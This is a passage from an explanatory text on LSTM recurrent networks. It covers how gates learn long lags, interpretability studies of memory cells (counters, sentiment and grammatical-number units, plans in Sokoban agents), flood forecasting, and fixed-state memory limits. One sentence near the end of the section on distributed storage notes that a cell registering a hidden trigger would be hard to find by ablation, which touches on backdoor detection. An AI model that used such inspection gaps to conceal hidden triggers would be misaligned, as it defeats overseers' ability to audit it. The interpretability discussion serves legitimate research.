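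When all training examples were long, all three types of network (conventional, GRU and LSTM) learned the task on short sequences, but their accuracy fell to about 50% as the sequences grew. The conventional network failed first. Making 20% of the training examples short helped only the networks with gates. GRUs and LSTMs then kept an average accuracy of roughly 90% or more at every length tested, while the conventional network stayed near 50% on long sequences, even with 24 units instead of 10.

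Faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures. In the thesis, Fan also checked the networks by having them classify one-dimensional versions of handwritten digits. The GRU and LSTM reached about the accuracy that other researchers had reported for a GRU.

Two GRU runs on sequences of 100 steps, with a single group of symbols, differed in whether training included short examples. With long examples only, accuracy rose to about 70% on the training data but stayed near 50% on new sequences, so the network was memorizing examples. The largest error signal at the start of the sequence was about 10^−12. With 40% short examples, accuracy on the training data improved first, while accuracy on new long sequences stayed near 50%. Around the 60th pass through the data, both rose quickly to 100%. In this run, error signals at the start of the sequence reached 10^−4 to 10^−3.

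In the successful run, the GRU's update gate rose at distractors, so the network kept more of its old state, and fell at informative symbols, so the network replaced more of it. In the failed run, the gate's values were nearly the same for both. An LSTM's state also changed less at distractors than at informative symbols.

The short examples also have to include some distractors. Fan and colleagues varied the size of the final stretch that held both informative symbols and got the best results with intermediate sizes, including the ten steps used in the main experiments. The network gets little practice at ignoring anything between the two symbols if the stretch is very small, while a very large stretch makes the lag long again.

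### Transfer from one group of symbols to another

A network might learn from short examples only how to handle the symbols in them. To test this, Fan and colleagues included short examples for the group of 2 and 3 but only long examples for the group of 0 and 1. Short examples still made up about 20% of all training data.

GRUs and LSTMs averaged above roughly 90% on the group with short examples. On longer sequences from the other group, they reached about 70–85%, compared with 50% when neither group had short examples. Swapping the roles of the two groups gave a similar result.

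Both groups share the same distractors, so a gate that has learned to ignore them for one group can also protect the other group's symbols. This means a network can learn to hold an input over a long lag even if that input never appears in a short training example. But the network still has to learn to write and compare the new symbols, which may explain why transfer was only partial.

### Comparison with Mamba and xLSTM

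Fan and colleagues also tested two newer recurrent designs, Mamba and xLSTM. Mamba's rate of forgetting depends on the current input, and xLSTM is an extended LSTM with exponential gates. They used the task with one group of symbols, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Network | Long examples only | With 40% short examples |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Falls towards 50% | 100% up to 80 steps, then about 85–95% |
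| minLSTM and minGRU | Fall towards 50% | 100% in every run |
| Mamba and xLSTM | Average above 80%, with some failed runs | Matched or exceeded by the networks above |

The simplified minLSTM and its GRU counterpart, minGRU, also failed on long examples. Their gates do not read the previous hidden state, so the failure cannot be caused only by gates that do. Once short examples were available, these small networks did at least as well as the newer designs.

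Fan and colleagues say it is unclear why Mamba and xLSTM learn more reliably from long examples. One possible reason is their starting values. The LSTM's gate biases started as small random numbers, which put its forget gates near 0.5. Mamba started with small time steps, which make its state decay slowly, and xLSTM started with a special pattern of biases from its official code. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the designs or the starting values made the difference.

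Fan and colleagues also note that they observed the gates without intervening in them, so the changes they measured may accompany successful learning without causing it. They leave open how to find or add useful short examples in large collections of real text or images. Ordinary data may already contain many such examples. In English, for instance, a verb often comes right after its subject and only sometimes many words later.

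### Why the 1997 networks learned from long lags alone

The 1997 networks succeeded at lags of up to 1,000 steps without any short examples. An important difference is that the 1997 cell had no forget gate, so it retained values from the start, and the network only had to learn when to write and read. In the LSTMs that Fan and colleagues trained, the forget gate first had to rise from about 0.5. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also used biases to start the input gates nearly shut in several tasks, but these cannot explain the success on the naming task at a lag of 1,000, which used no biases.

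The tasks also differ. In the 1997 tasks, storing a single relevant input already reduces the error. Fan and colleagues instead chose an exclusive-or, the kind of problem that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had expected to be hard. Fan and colleagues trained with the full gradient, so the full gradient alone does not remove this difficulty.

Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, provide evidence that starting values matter. They trained LSTMs and GRUs on the adding problem at lengths of 100 to 400, and on a recall task in which the network must name the first symbol after a gap of up to about 250 steps. Of the 720 runs, 360 used chrono initialization, which sets the starting biases according to the expected lag, and all 360 succeeded within 5,000 weight updates. When the assumed lag was about four times too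 long or too short, 119 of 120 further runs still succeeded.

Networks with conventional starting values learned slowly or not at all at the longer lengths. For the LSTM, the conventional value was a forget gate bias of 1. On the adding problem at a length of 200, none of five such LSTMs succeeded within 5,000 updates, but all five did within 20,000. On the recall task at a length of 45, none succeeded within 5,000 updates and three did within 20,000.

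The networks in the exclusive-or study may have needed more training. With four classes, batches of 500 sequences and at most 500 passes through the data, each network received no more than 4,000 updates. But more updates might not have helped, because the GRU that memorized its training examples stayed at chance on new ones.

Kholodniak and Prokhorov did not test exclusive-or, and Fan and colleagues did not start their LSTMs with forget gates near 1. Starting the gates near 1 would keep the first symbol in the cell, but the network would still have to learn to compare it with the second. Training a chrono-initialized LSTM only on long exclusive-or examples would show how much of the failure comes from the forget gate and how much from the task.

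## What trained memory cells hold

Training, not the designer, determines what each memory cell stores, and the finished network carries no labels. Researchers have to infer what a cell holds, and their evidence comes in three grades. A cell from the naming task, with a state of 1.71 after x and −1.71 after y, can illustrate them:

- Correlation: the state is positive in sequences that began with x and negative in those that began with y.
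- Decoding: a simple classifier, known as a probe, reads the state and identifies the first symbol of sequences outside its training data.
- Intervention: a researcher changes the state from 1.71 to −1.71 in the middle of a sequence, and the network then answers y.

A cell can match a feature by chance, especially if a researcher picks it out from hundreds. Even when information can be decoded from the state, the network may not use it. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, therefore separates methods that find such cells from methods that test their importance. A common test is ablation, which fixes a cell's activation at zero or another constant and measures how the network's performance changes.

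Interventions can mislead too. If two cells hold the same record, removing one may not affect the output. A large enough change to a cell can also disrupt the network regardless of what the cell holds, so a good test includes random changes of the same size for comparison.

### Counting with a memory cell

Counting is a good place to start, because the right gate settings follow from the equations and researchers can check whether training finds them. Consider strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A cell can recognize them if its forget and input gates stay near 1 and its candidate is near 1 for a and near −1 for b:

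| Symbol read | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A final state of 0 means that the numbers of a's and b's match. Other cells only need to check that no a comes after a b. If an equal number of c's must follow, a second cell can add 1 for each b and subtract 1 for each c.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten cells each on both languages. For the language of a's and b's, the training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM stayed correct up to 256 of each. The GRU made mistakes even within its training range, accepting strings with one extra b once they had more than 38 a's. On 1,000 test strings with equal or nearly equal numbers of letters, the LSTM was right on 100% and the GRU on 87.0%. With c's added,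 the figures were 98.6% and 86.9%.

Plots of the LSTM's cell states showed one cell rising and falling with the count in the first language and two cells doing so in the second. The GRU had no clear counters.

The GRU's coupled gates and bounded state make counting difficult. With an update gate of 0.99 and a candidate of 1 for each a and −1 for each b, the first a raises the state by 0.01, but the hundredth raises it by only 0.004, because each step also shrinks the old state. After 100 a's the state is 0.63, and it returns to zero after only 49 b's. Other settings can count within a limited range, but they require precise gate values between 0 and 1. The LSTM can count with its gates open as far as they will go, which is easier to learn in training.

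The LSTM's counter is imperfect. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, the cell holds 1 instead of 0, and one more b brings it almost to 0. The trained LSTM failed in this way on long strings, rejecting those with equal numbers of a's and b's and accepting those with one extra b. This supports the interpretation of the plots, although Weiss and colleagues did not test it by altering the counting cells.

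A leaking forget gate causes a larger error. A gate at 0.999 easily preserves a sign over 100 steps, but after 100 a's and 100 b's it leaves the counter at −9.1 instead of 0, because the a's came first and their contribution has faded more. To keep this error below 0.5, the gate would have to be about 0.99995.

*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Weiss and colleagues class the LSTM as more powerful, alongside machines that also have counters. On a real computer, the LSTM's counting is limited too, because 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can no longer add 1 to a number above about 16.8 million. The practical difference is that an LSTM can learn a counting rule that holds for sequences much longer than those it was trained on.

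An LSTM with coupled input and forget gates also loses the ability to count without limit in one cell. Greff and colleagues found that coupling did no significant harm in their tests, so their tasks probably require little such counting. Weiss and colleagues expect the loss to matter more for text that encodes sentence structure with nested brackets.

### Cells that follow quotations and line length

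Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for interpretable cells in networks trained on ordinary data. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and in the Linux kernel's source code (about 6.2 million). They coloured each character of the text according to a cell's value at that point.

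Some cells had a clear pattern. One switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Another started each line high and fell slowly until the line ended, so its value showed the position in the line. In the source code, cells tracked comments, the conditions of if statements and the depth of indentation.

The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters in one passage, although training sent errors back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter quotations and also work on longer ones. This fits what Fan and colleagues later found, that gates can learn from short examples to hold information over long lags.

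Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and they describe these cells as nearly perfect integrators. A threshold of 0.9 is too low to establish that, because gates above it can differ greatly in how much they keep. Over 230 steps, a gate at 0.99 keeps 10% of a value, while a gate just above 0.9 keeps practically nothing.

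The networks used distant context. On the source code, the best LSTM had an error of 0.840, compared with 0.889 for a conventional model that predicted each character from the previous 20. Its advantage was clearest on special characters that depend on distant text. But Karpathy and colleagues did not change the quotation cell to see whether the network would fail to close a quotation, so the evidence for that cell is correlational.

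*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) describes a recurrent network that calculated the value of expressions with plus and minus signs. Two of its cells changed sharply whenever the current operation switched from addition to subtraction, and they looked equally important in a plot of their activations. The weights to the output showed that one of them influenced the answer and the other hardly did.

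Sometimes the feature itself is uncertain. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) compares the cells of an LSTM that predicts river flow with estimates of the water stored in snow and soil. The estimates come from an established hydrological model because the data contain no measurements of these amounts. A match would show that a cell follows the model's estimate, which may differ from the real amount.

### A single cell for sentiment

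In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) combined decoding with intervention. They trained a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 cells to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. In this LSTM variant, the current input also scales the contribution of the previous hidden state.

Radford and colleagues then used the final cell states to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier using all 4,096 cells was right on 92.88% of the reviews, and a threshold on one cell, which they called the sentiment unit, reached 92.30%. The network had never received sentiment labels. They suggest that it learned the feature because a reviewer's opinion helps to predict the words that follow.

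Radford and colleagues intervened by holding the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews written at 1 were positive, while those written at −1 all contained negative sentences but sometimes positive ones too. They note that the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, which may explain the difference.

Radford and colleagues concluded that this one cell held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that conclusion by deleting the cell from the classifier's input and retraining the classifier.

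| Cells available to the classifier | Film sentences | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Deleting the sentiment unit hardly mattered, so other cells must contain much of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 cells, and most did better on the film sentences than the sentiment unit did alone.

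These results are consistent with the intervention, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the cell from a separate classifier, not from the network that writes reviews. Fixing the cell's value is enough to change the text, even though the information it carries is also available elsewhere.

The final cell state depends heavily on recent words, so it does not simply store the overall opinion of a review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every film sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all cells fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. In the long reviews, one extra word made little difference, but ten reduced accuracy to about 50%. The accuracy of a classifier that used the average cell state over the whole text barely changed. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

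### Holding a subject's number until the verb

Grammar provides a clearer case of storage. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", not the closer noun "cars". A language model therefore has to store whether the subject is singular or plural until it predicts the verb.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM trained on Wikipedia chooses the singular or plural form of a verb to match its subject. The network had two layers of 650 cells. The researchers set the activation of each of the 1,300 cells to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the network still preferred the correct verb form. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

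Only two cells, when disabled, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance in the hardest sentences. Cell 988 mattered when the subject was singular and cell 776 when it was plural.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without cell 988 | Without cell 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | Drop below 10% | Drop below 10% |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | Drop below 10% |
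| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | Drop below 10% | 48.0% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | 54.0% | Drop below 10% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | Drop below 10% | 63.7% |

Lakretz and colleagues also recorded the gates. In "the boy near the cars greets", the singular cell goes through these steps:

1. At "boy", the forget gate falls and clears the old content. The input gate opens, and the candidate writes a negative value, which is this cell's code for a singular subject.
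2. During "near the cars", the forget gate stays close to 1 and keeps that value. The input gate closes, so "cars" cannot overwrite it.
3. After "cars", when the network has to predict the verb, the output gate opens. The cell's weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so its negative value makes "greets" more likely.

The input gate does not close completely until one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number. The plural cell works the same way but opens its input gate for plural subjects.

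These gates need a signal that a subject's verb is still to come, and a third cell, 1150, seems to provide it. The cell's value rises between subject and verb and drops right after the verb, even when another clause comes between them. Lakretz and colleagues found the cell with a probe that estimated how deeply each word was nested in the sentence.

The weights from cell 1150 to the forget gates of both number cells are strongly positive, and those to their input gates are strongly negative. They lie 7 to 16 standard deviations from the average incoming weight. While cell 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number cells keep their stored values. When cell 1150 turns negative, they can store the number of a new subject. Removing the whole group of cells that track sentence structure made agreement worse in most sentences with an intervening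 noun, but Lakretz and colleagues do not report a separate effect for cell 1150.

Other cells also encoded number. A probe that used all cells except 776 and 988 could decode the subject's number for several words. Its output became wrong at "cars" because these other cells had switched to the number of the latest noun. Ten of them had output weights similar to those of the two number cells. Removing all ten at once harmed performance on simple sentences, although removing any single cell had not.

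Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two number cells almost always held the correct number, even when the network produced the wrong verb form. They suspect that the cells tracking the latest noun sometimes outweighed the number cells.

### Plans in agents that play Sokoban

Researchers have more recently studied agents that act over many steps. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player must push four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent for such games. It learns from rewards alone and has no built-in model of how the game works.

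A convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, has a set of cells for each square of the board. It updates every square with the same weights, using the square's own state and those of its neighbours. The DRC studied here has three such layers, each with 32 cells per square, and runs all three layers three times before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the cell state at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the picture of the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

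To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the cell state at squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

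| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns of similar size often succeeded in about a third of cases. The probes' patterns succeeded much more often in every layer, so the cell state contained a plan that guided the agent's moves.

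Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on difficult levels. Their probe for box movements predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They scored each probe out of 100 on how well it decoded its feature, and measured how often a change based on that probe altered the agent's action as intended.

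| Feature | Decoding score | Average effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The next box was easier to decode than the agent's direction, but changing either had little effect. A small effect does not prove that the agent ignores a feature, because Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square at a time, which left the old plan in the rest of the state. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

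The probes were also part of the problem, because they gave weight to cells that correlated with the plan but did not drive it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden state directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They call the cells at the same position in each square's set a "channel", and the three layers have 96 channels in total. In 59 of them, activity at a square indicated that a box or the agent would later move from there in a particular direction. Changing the channels for the agent's movements redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe under its most favourable measure.

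An agent in Sokoban sees the whole board at every step, so it could in principle work out its plan again each time. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether it does by erasing what chosen channels carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random. The agent therefore relies on a stored plan.

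Some of these channels store a move until it is needed. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move while a short-term channel handles the first. Once the first box has passed, the second move transfers to the short-term channel. The number cells also store information well before it affects the output.

The two studies differ on whether the agent holds competing plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that it held several plans at once. In 2025, they built a level with two equally good routes and saw both in the channels at first, until the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they removed the connections that caused this suppression, both routes stayed active.

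*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) provides further evidence that such agents benefit from carrying information between moves. With a small computing budget per move, the best recurrent agent had four layers and outperformed the best non-recurrent agent, which had eight. This comparison measures the overall benefit of recurrence, not what the cells hold.

### A few cells or many

The LSTM's design may encourage storage in single cells. Each cell has its own forget gate, so a single gate staying near 1 can keep a value over a long lag, whereas a value spread over 100 cells needs many gates to stay near 1 at once. Radford and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the sentiment unit. The findings on grammatical number fit this idea, since the long-lasting record was in two cells and the short-lived one was spread over many.

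Long-lived information is sometimes more spread out. The Sokoban agent spreads its plan over dozens of channels, with several for each direction. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* describes networks that had to recall earlier rows of a pattern. Swapping the contents of the LSTM cells between inputs showed that the cells carried some of the rows and other parts of the network carried the rest. Networks with the same design but different random starting values carried different rows in their cells.

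If one cell holds a record, an inspector can find that cell by removing cells one at a time, then watch it while the network runs. A network the size of the one Lakretz and colleagues studied requires 1,300 such tests. If two cells hold copies of the record, removing either one may have no effect, and checking every pair takes 844,350 tests. Larger groups soon become impossible to test exhaustively.

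A probe can read information spread over many cells, but an inspector has to train it on labelled examples, and so must already suspect what the network stores. Findings about one network may also not apply to another. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own version of the review network, it also developed a sentiment unit, but with positive and negative reversed.

A test on ordinary data can miss information even when a single cell holds it. On sentences taken from real text, removing the plural cell reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular cell had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues saw the singular cell's importance only when they constructed sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb. A cell that registers a hidden trigger would be even harder to find this way, because the inspector would not know which inputs to construct.

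## The sequential tasks LSTM serves and the limits of its memory

A memory cell is useful only when the network needs information that its current input lacks. This is true in speech, translation, many games and river forecasting, where LSTMs have done well. How much a network can remember depends on the size of its state and on what it learns to keep during training.

### When a task needs memory

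A task needs memory if two sequences can end with the same input and still require different outputs. A network that computes its output from the current input alone gives both sequences the same answer, so it is wrong on at least one of them.

For agents, this situation is called partial observability, because the agent's current observation leaves out something that affects its best action. Suppose a robot sees only the few squares around it. A light at the start of a corridor shows whether the exit is on the left or the right, and 50 steps later the robot reaches a junction that looks the same in both cases. A robot that acts only on its current view finds the exit half the time, but one that stores the light's signal in a single memory cell can find it every time. The robot would need no memory if a sign at the junction showed which way to turn.

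A river's flow depends on months of past weather, because snow and soil store water. In a simple model, the ground releases 2% of its stored water each day, so 30% of one day's rain is still in the ground after 60 days, 2.6% after 180 days and 0.06% after a year. A memory cell that adds each day's rain and has a forget gate of 0.98 follows the same rule. Modeling snow requires a gate that changes with the weather, staying near 1 during frost and falling during a thaw.

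A feedforward network could instead take in a whole year of daily weather at once, but with five variables a day it would need 1,825 inputs, each with its own weights.

### Speech, translation and games

A fraction of a second of audio often matches several speech sounds, so a speech recognizer has to use what came before. In 2013, Alex Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Geoffrey Hinton used LSTMs to reach a record-low error rate of 17.7% on a standard test of recognizing phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Google introduced an LSTM for speech recognition in Google Voice in 2015 and reported 49% fewer transcription errors. Its 2016 LSTM translation system cut translation errors by 60%. By 2017, Facebook was using LSTMs for about 4.5 billion translations a day.

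In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so an agent has to remember where it last saw an opponent. OpenAI's agent beat human players at Dota 2 in 2018, and DeepMind's AlphaStar excelled at StarCraft II in 2019. Both had an LSTM at their core, but they also relied on other network components and very long training, so their success doesn't show how much the LSTM contributed.

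In *xLSTM* (2024), Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, including Hochreiter, also cite an LSTM that controls the magnets of a nuclear fusion device. They consider LSTMs the best sequence models for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In language, however, a newer design, the transformer, overtook LSTMs after 2017.

### Flood forecasting and small devices

Large forecasting systems still use LSTMs. Nearing and Cohen (2026) report in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that an LSTM model produces the real-time river forecasts on Google's Flood Hub. Google released the code in June 2026. The Czech weather service had tested the system and found its forecasts comparable to those of traditional models calibrated for local rivers.

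Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. It has two LSTM layers of 512 cells each, reads 365 days of weather and predicts river flow up to seven days ahead. They scored it on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow. At places whose flow records were part of the training data, the median score was 0.83 for the current day and 0.64 seven days ahead. Where the model had no local flow records, the seven-day score was 0.48.

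Forecasts were most accurate in wet areas with snow and vegetation. Snow, soil and plants smooth out and delay the effect of rain, so past weather is a better guide to the current flow. In dry areas, rivers respond abruptly to storms, and accuracy depends mostly on the rainfall data. Better weather forecasts also account for much of the model's improvement over the previous version, so its scores reflect both its memory and the quality of those forecasts.

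In the previous version, one LSTM read the past weather and a small network converted its final state into the starting state of a second LSTM, which made the forecast. The second LSTM sometimes started with a cell state outside its normal range and took several steps to settle, which caused a jump at the start of the forecast. The new version avoids the handover by running both layers over the whole sequence.

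The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts designed an LSTM flood model for its real-time forecasting. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, trained it on 18,588 river basins with a window of 180 days. Extending the window to 365 days made almost no difference to accuracy. Going from 256 to 1,024 cells raised the median score only from 0.641 to 0.663, on a different scale where 1 is again perfect. A modest state and half a year of weather seem to be enough for this task. The score fell to 0.215 when the same model, with unchanged weights, received weather forecasts made ten days ahead.

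Google also uses an LSTM to forecast flash floods in cities. The model estimates whether a flood is likely within 24 hours in areas of 20 by 20 kilometres, according to Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*.

LSTMs also suit small devices, because their state does not grow with the length of the input. The two layers of Google's river model carry 2,048 numbers from one day to the next, or 8 kilobytes at 32 bits each. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 cells has about 2.1 million weights, which take more space than the state but are also fixed in number. Apple announced in 2016 that it would use an LSTM for the iPhone's typing suggestions.

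### What a state of fixed size can hold

A state of fixed size cannot store an arbitrarily long input exactly. A layer of 512 cells carries 1,024 numbers of 32 bits each, so it has at most 2^32,768 different states. With a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, there are 2^(10n) possible sequences of n symbols. When n exceeds 3,276, there are more sequences than states, so at least two sequences must lead to the same state, and the network cannot reproduce both, however it was trained.

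Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proves a similar limit for recall with some errors. The model reads pairs of keys and values, such as names and telephone numbers, and then has to give the value for one key. If its state has q bits, the vocabulary has V symbols and the model may be wrong with probability ε, it can recall at most

q / ((1 − ε) × log₂ V − 1)

pairs. For the layer above and an error rate of 10%, this gives 32,768 / (9 − 1) = 4,096 pairs. The proof rests on the fact that the model must compute every answer from its state. Each value is independent of the others and needs about log₂ V bits, so the state must have room for all of them.

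Zhou presents the result as a trade-off between recall, state size and computation per step, but the proof uses only the state size. A model can avoid the limit by rereading its input, but the input then has to be stored outside the state.

The limit is also high. For a small network with a Mamba-like state, Zhou calculates a maximum of 18,724 pairs but notes that practical recall is far lower. A trained LSTM rarely uses the full capacity of its state, because its gates let stored values decay and small differences get lost. On sequences of ordinary length, what the network learns to keep therefore matters more than the theoretical maximum.

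### How far back language models looked

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier text LSTM language models used. They gave a trained network only the most recent words and compared its predictions with those it made from the full text. With 150 words of news or 250 words of Wikipedia, its perplexity was only about 1% higher than with the full text. The pattern was the same for networks of other sizes and with other training settings.

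The amount of useful context depended on the word being predicted. For common words, context more than 50 words back hardly mattered, while rare words benefited from over 200 words of context. For words such as "the", the last ten words were enough.

Khandelwal and colleagues then changed the earlier text in different ways:

- Shuffling words within a stretch of 20 mattered little if the stretch was more than 20 words back.
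- Shuffling everything more than 50 words back had no effect.
- Replacing those distant words with other text did make predictions worse.

The network therefore kept a rough record of the topic but lost the order of distant words. It could often repeat a word that had appeared among the last 50. If a word had appeared only further back, replacing it there did not affect how well the network predicted it again.

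These figures describe networks from 2018, trained on about one to two million words. They measure what the networks used for prediction, which may be less than their cells could hold. The figures fit the mostly short time constants that other researchers found in LSTM language models. A cell at the upper end of that range, though, with a time constant of about 150 steps, still keeps 26% of a value after 200 words.

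### Long memory in the statistical sense

Statisticians define "long memory" for a series of numbers whose average and variability do not change over time. The series' autocovariance at lag k measures how strongly values k steps apart vary together. The series has long memory if its autocovariances at all lags add up to infinity, and short memory if they add up to a finite positive number.

What matters is how fast the connection fades. The table compares exponential fading with the slower, polynomial kind.

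| Lag k | 0.99^k | k^(−0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^−44 | 0.16 |
| Sum over all lags from 1 | 99 | Infinite |

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?*, proved that an LSTM has short memory under certain conditions, with the influence of any past value fading exponentially. The network must run without outside input, so that each new input is its last output plus random noise. Its forget gates must also stay below some fixed value less than 1.

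The second condition is easy to meet, because a sigmoid gate with finite weights and bounded inputs always stays below some fixed value less than 1. A gate that never exceeds 0.9999 meets it, yet can keep 90% of a value over 1,000 steps. The theorem therefore describes how memory fades in the very long run, and an LSTM with short memory in the statistical sense can still solve the naming task at a lag of 1,000.

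The condition on input also limits the result. A river model, for example, receives new weather data every day, and the weather may itself have long memory. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a second definition, under which a network has long memory if the influence of past inputs on its output fades polynomially. They added a filter that gives the LSTM access to older cell states with slowly fading weights, and reported better results on several datasets with long-range dependence. An ordinary LSTM can approximate polynomial fading over a limited range by combining cells with different time constants.

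### Computing steps in order

An LSTM's gates at step t depend on the hidden state at step t − 1. A computer therefore cannot compute step 1,000 before step 999, even if it has the whole training sequence and thousands of processors. It can process many sequences at once, but each sequence still takes as many rounds of computation as it has steps.

This restriction disappears if the gates and the new content depend only on the current input, as in minLSTM. Each step then has the form c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + w(t), where w(t) is the amount written, and the computer can work out every f and w in advance. Two steps combine into one of the same form:

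c(2) = f(2) × f(1) × c(0) + [f(2) × w(1) + w(2)]

The computer can combine all neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A sequence of 1,024 steps takes about ten such rounds to reach the final state.

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, uses a similar update. It computes a step size from the current input. A large step clears much of the old state and writes the current input strongly, while a small step leaves the state almost unchanged. Like minLSTM, Mamba has a fixed-size state and is subject to Zhou's limit on recall. Mamba and minLSTM differ in how reliably their gates learn from long examples alone.

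More recent work suggests that recurrent networks can train in parallel even though each hidden state depends on the previous one. *ParaRNN* (2025) reports that classical recurrent networks trained this way perform about as well as modern designs and train no more slowly. Sequential training is therefore less of an obstacle than it was when transformers replaced LSTMs, though recurrent networks still generate text one step at a time.

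### Transformers and changing facts

In each layer, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token (a word or part of a word). To process a new token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with all the stored keys. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query. This operation, called attention, lets the network directly retrieve a name from much earlier in the text, without having had to select it for storage earlier.

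This takes more memory and computation as the text grows. In a transformer with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per key or value and 16 bits per number, each token adds about half a megabyte to the store, which reaches 4.3 gigabytes after 8,192 tokens. An LSTM with 32 layers of 4,096 cells carries a cell state and a hidden state in each layer, so its entire memory is as large as the transformer's record of a single token. Attention also compares each new token with all earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons. Later transformers use smaller keys and values, but Zhou points out that their stores still grow with the text.

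Many newer models combine the two approaches. Zhou gives the example of Jamba, which has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Its store still grows, but more slowly, and its attention layers can look up exact details.

Recurrent networks have an advantage when they must track a fact that keeps changing. The simplest example is parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. A network only needs to hold "even" or "odd" and switch at every 1. Pöppel and colleagues tested small networks on parity and similar tasks, including sequences longer than those in training. In the table, a score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect performance. Llama is a transformer.

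| Task | LSTM | Llama | Mamba |
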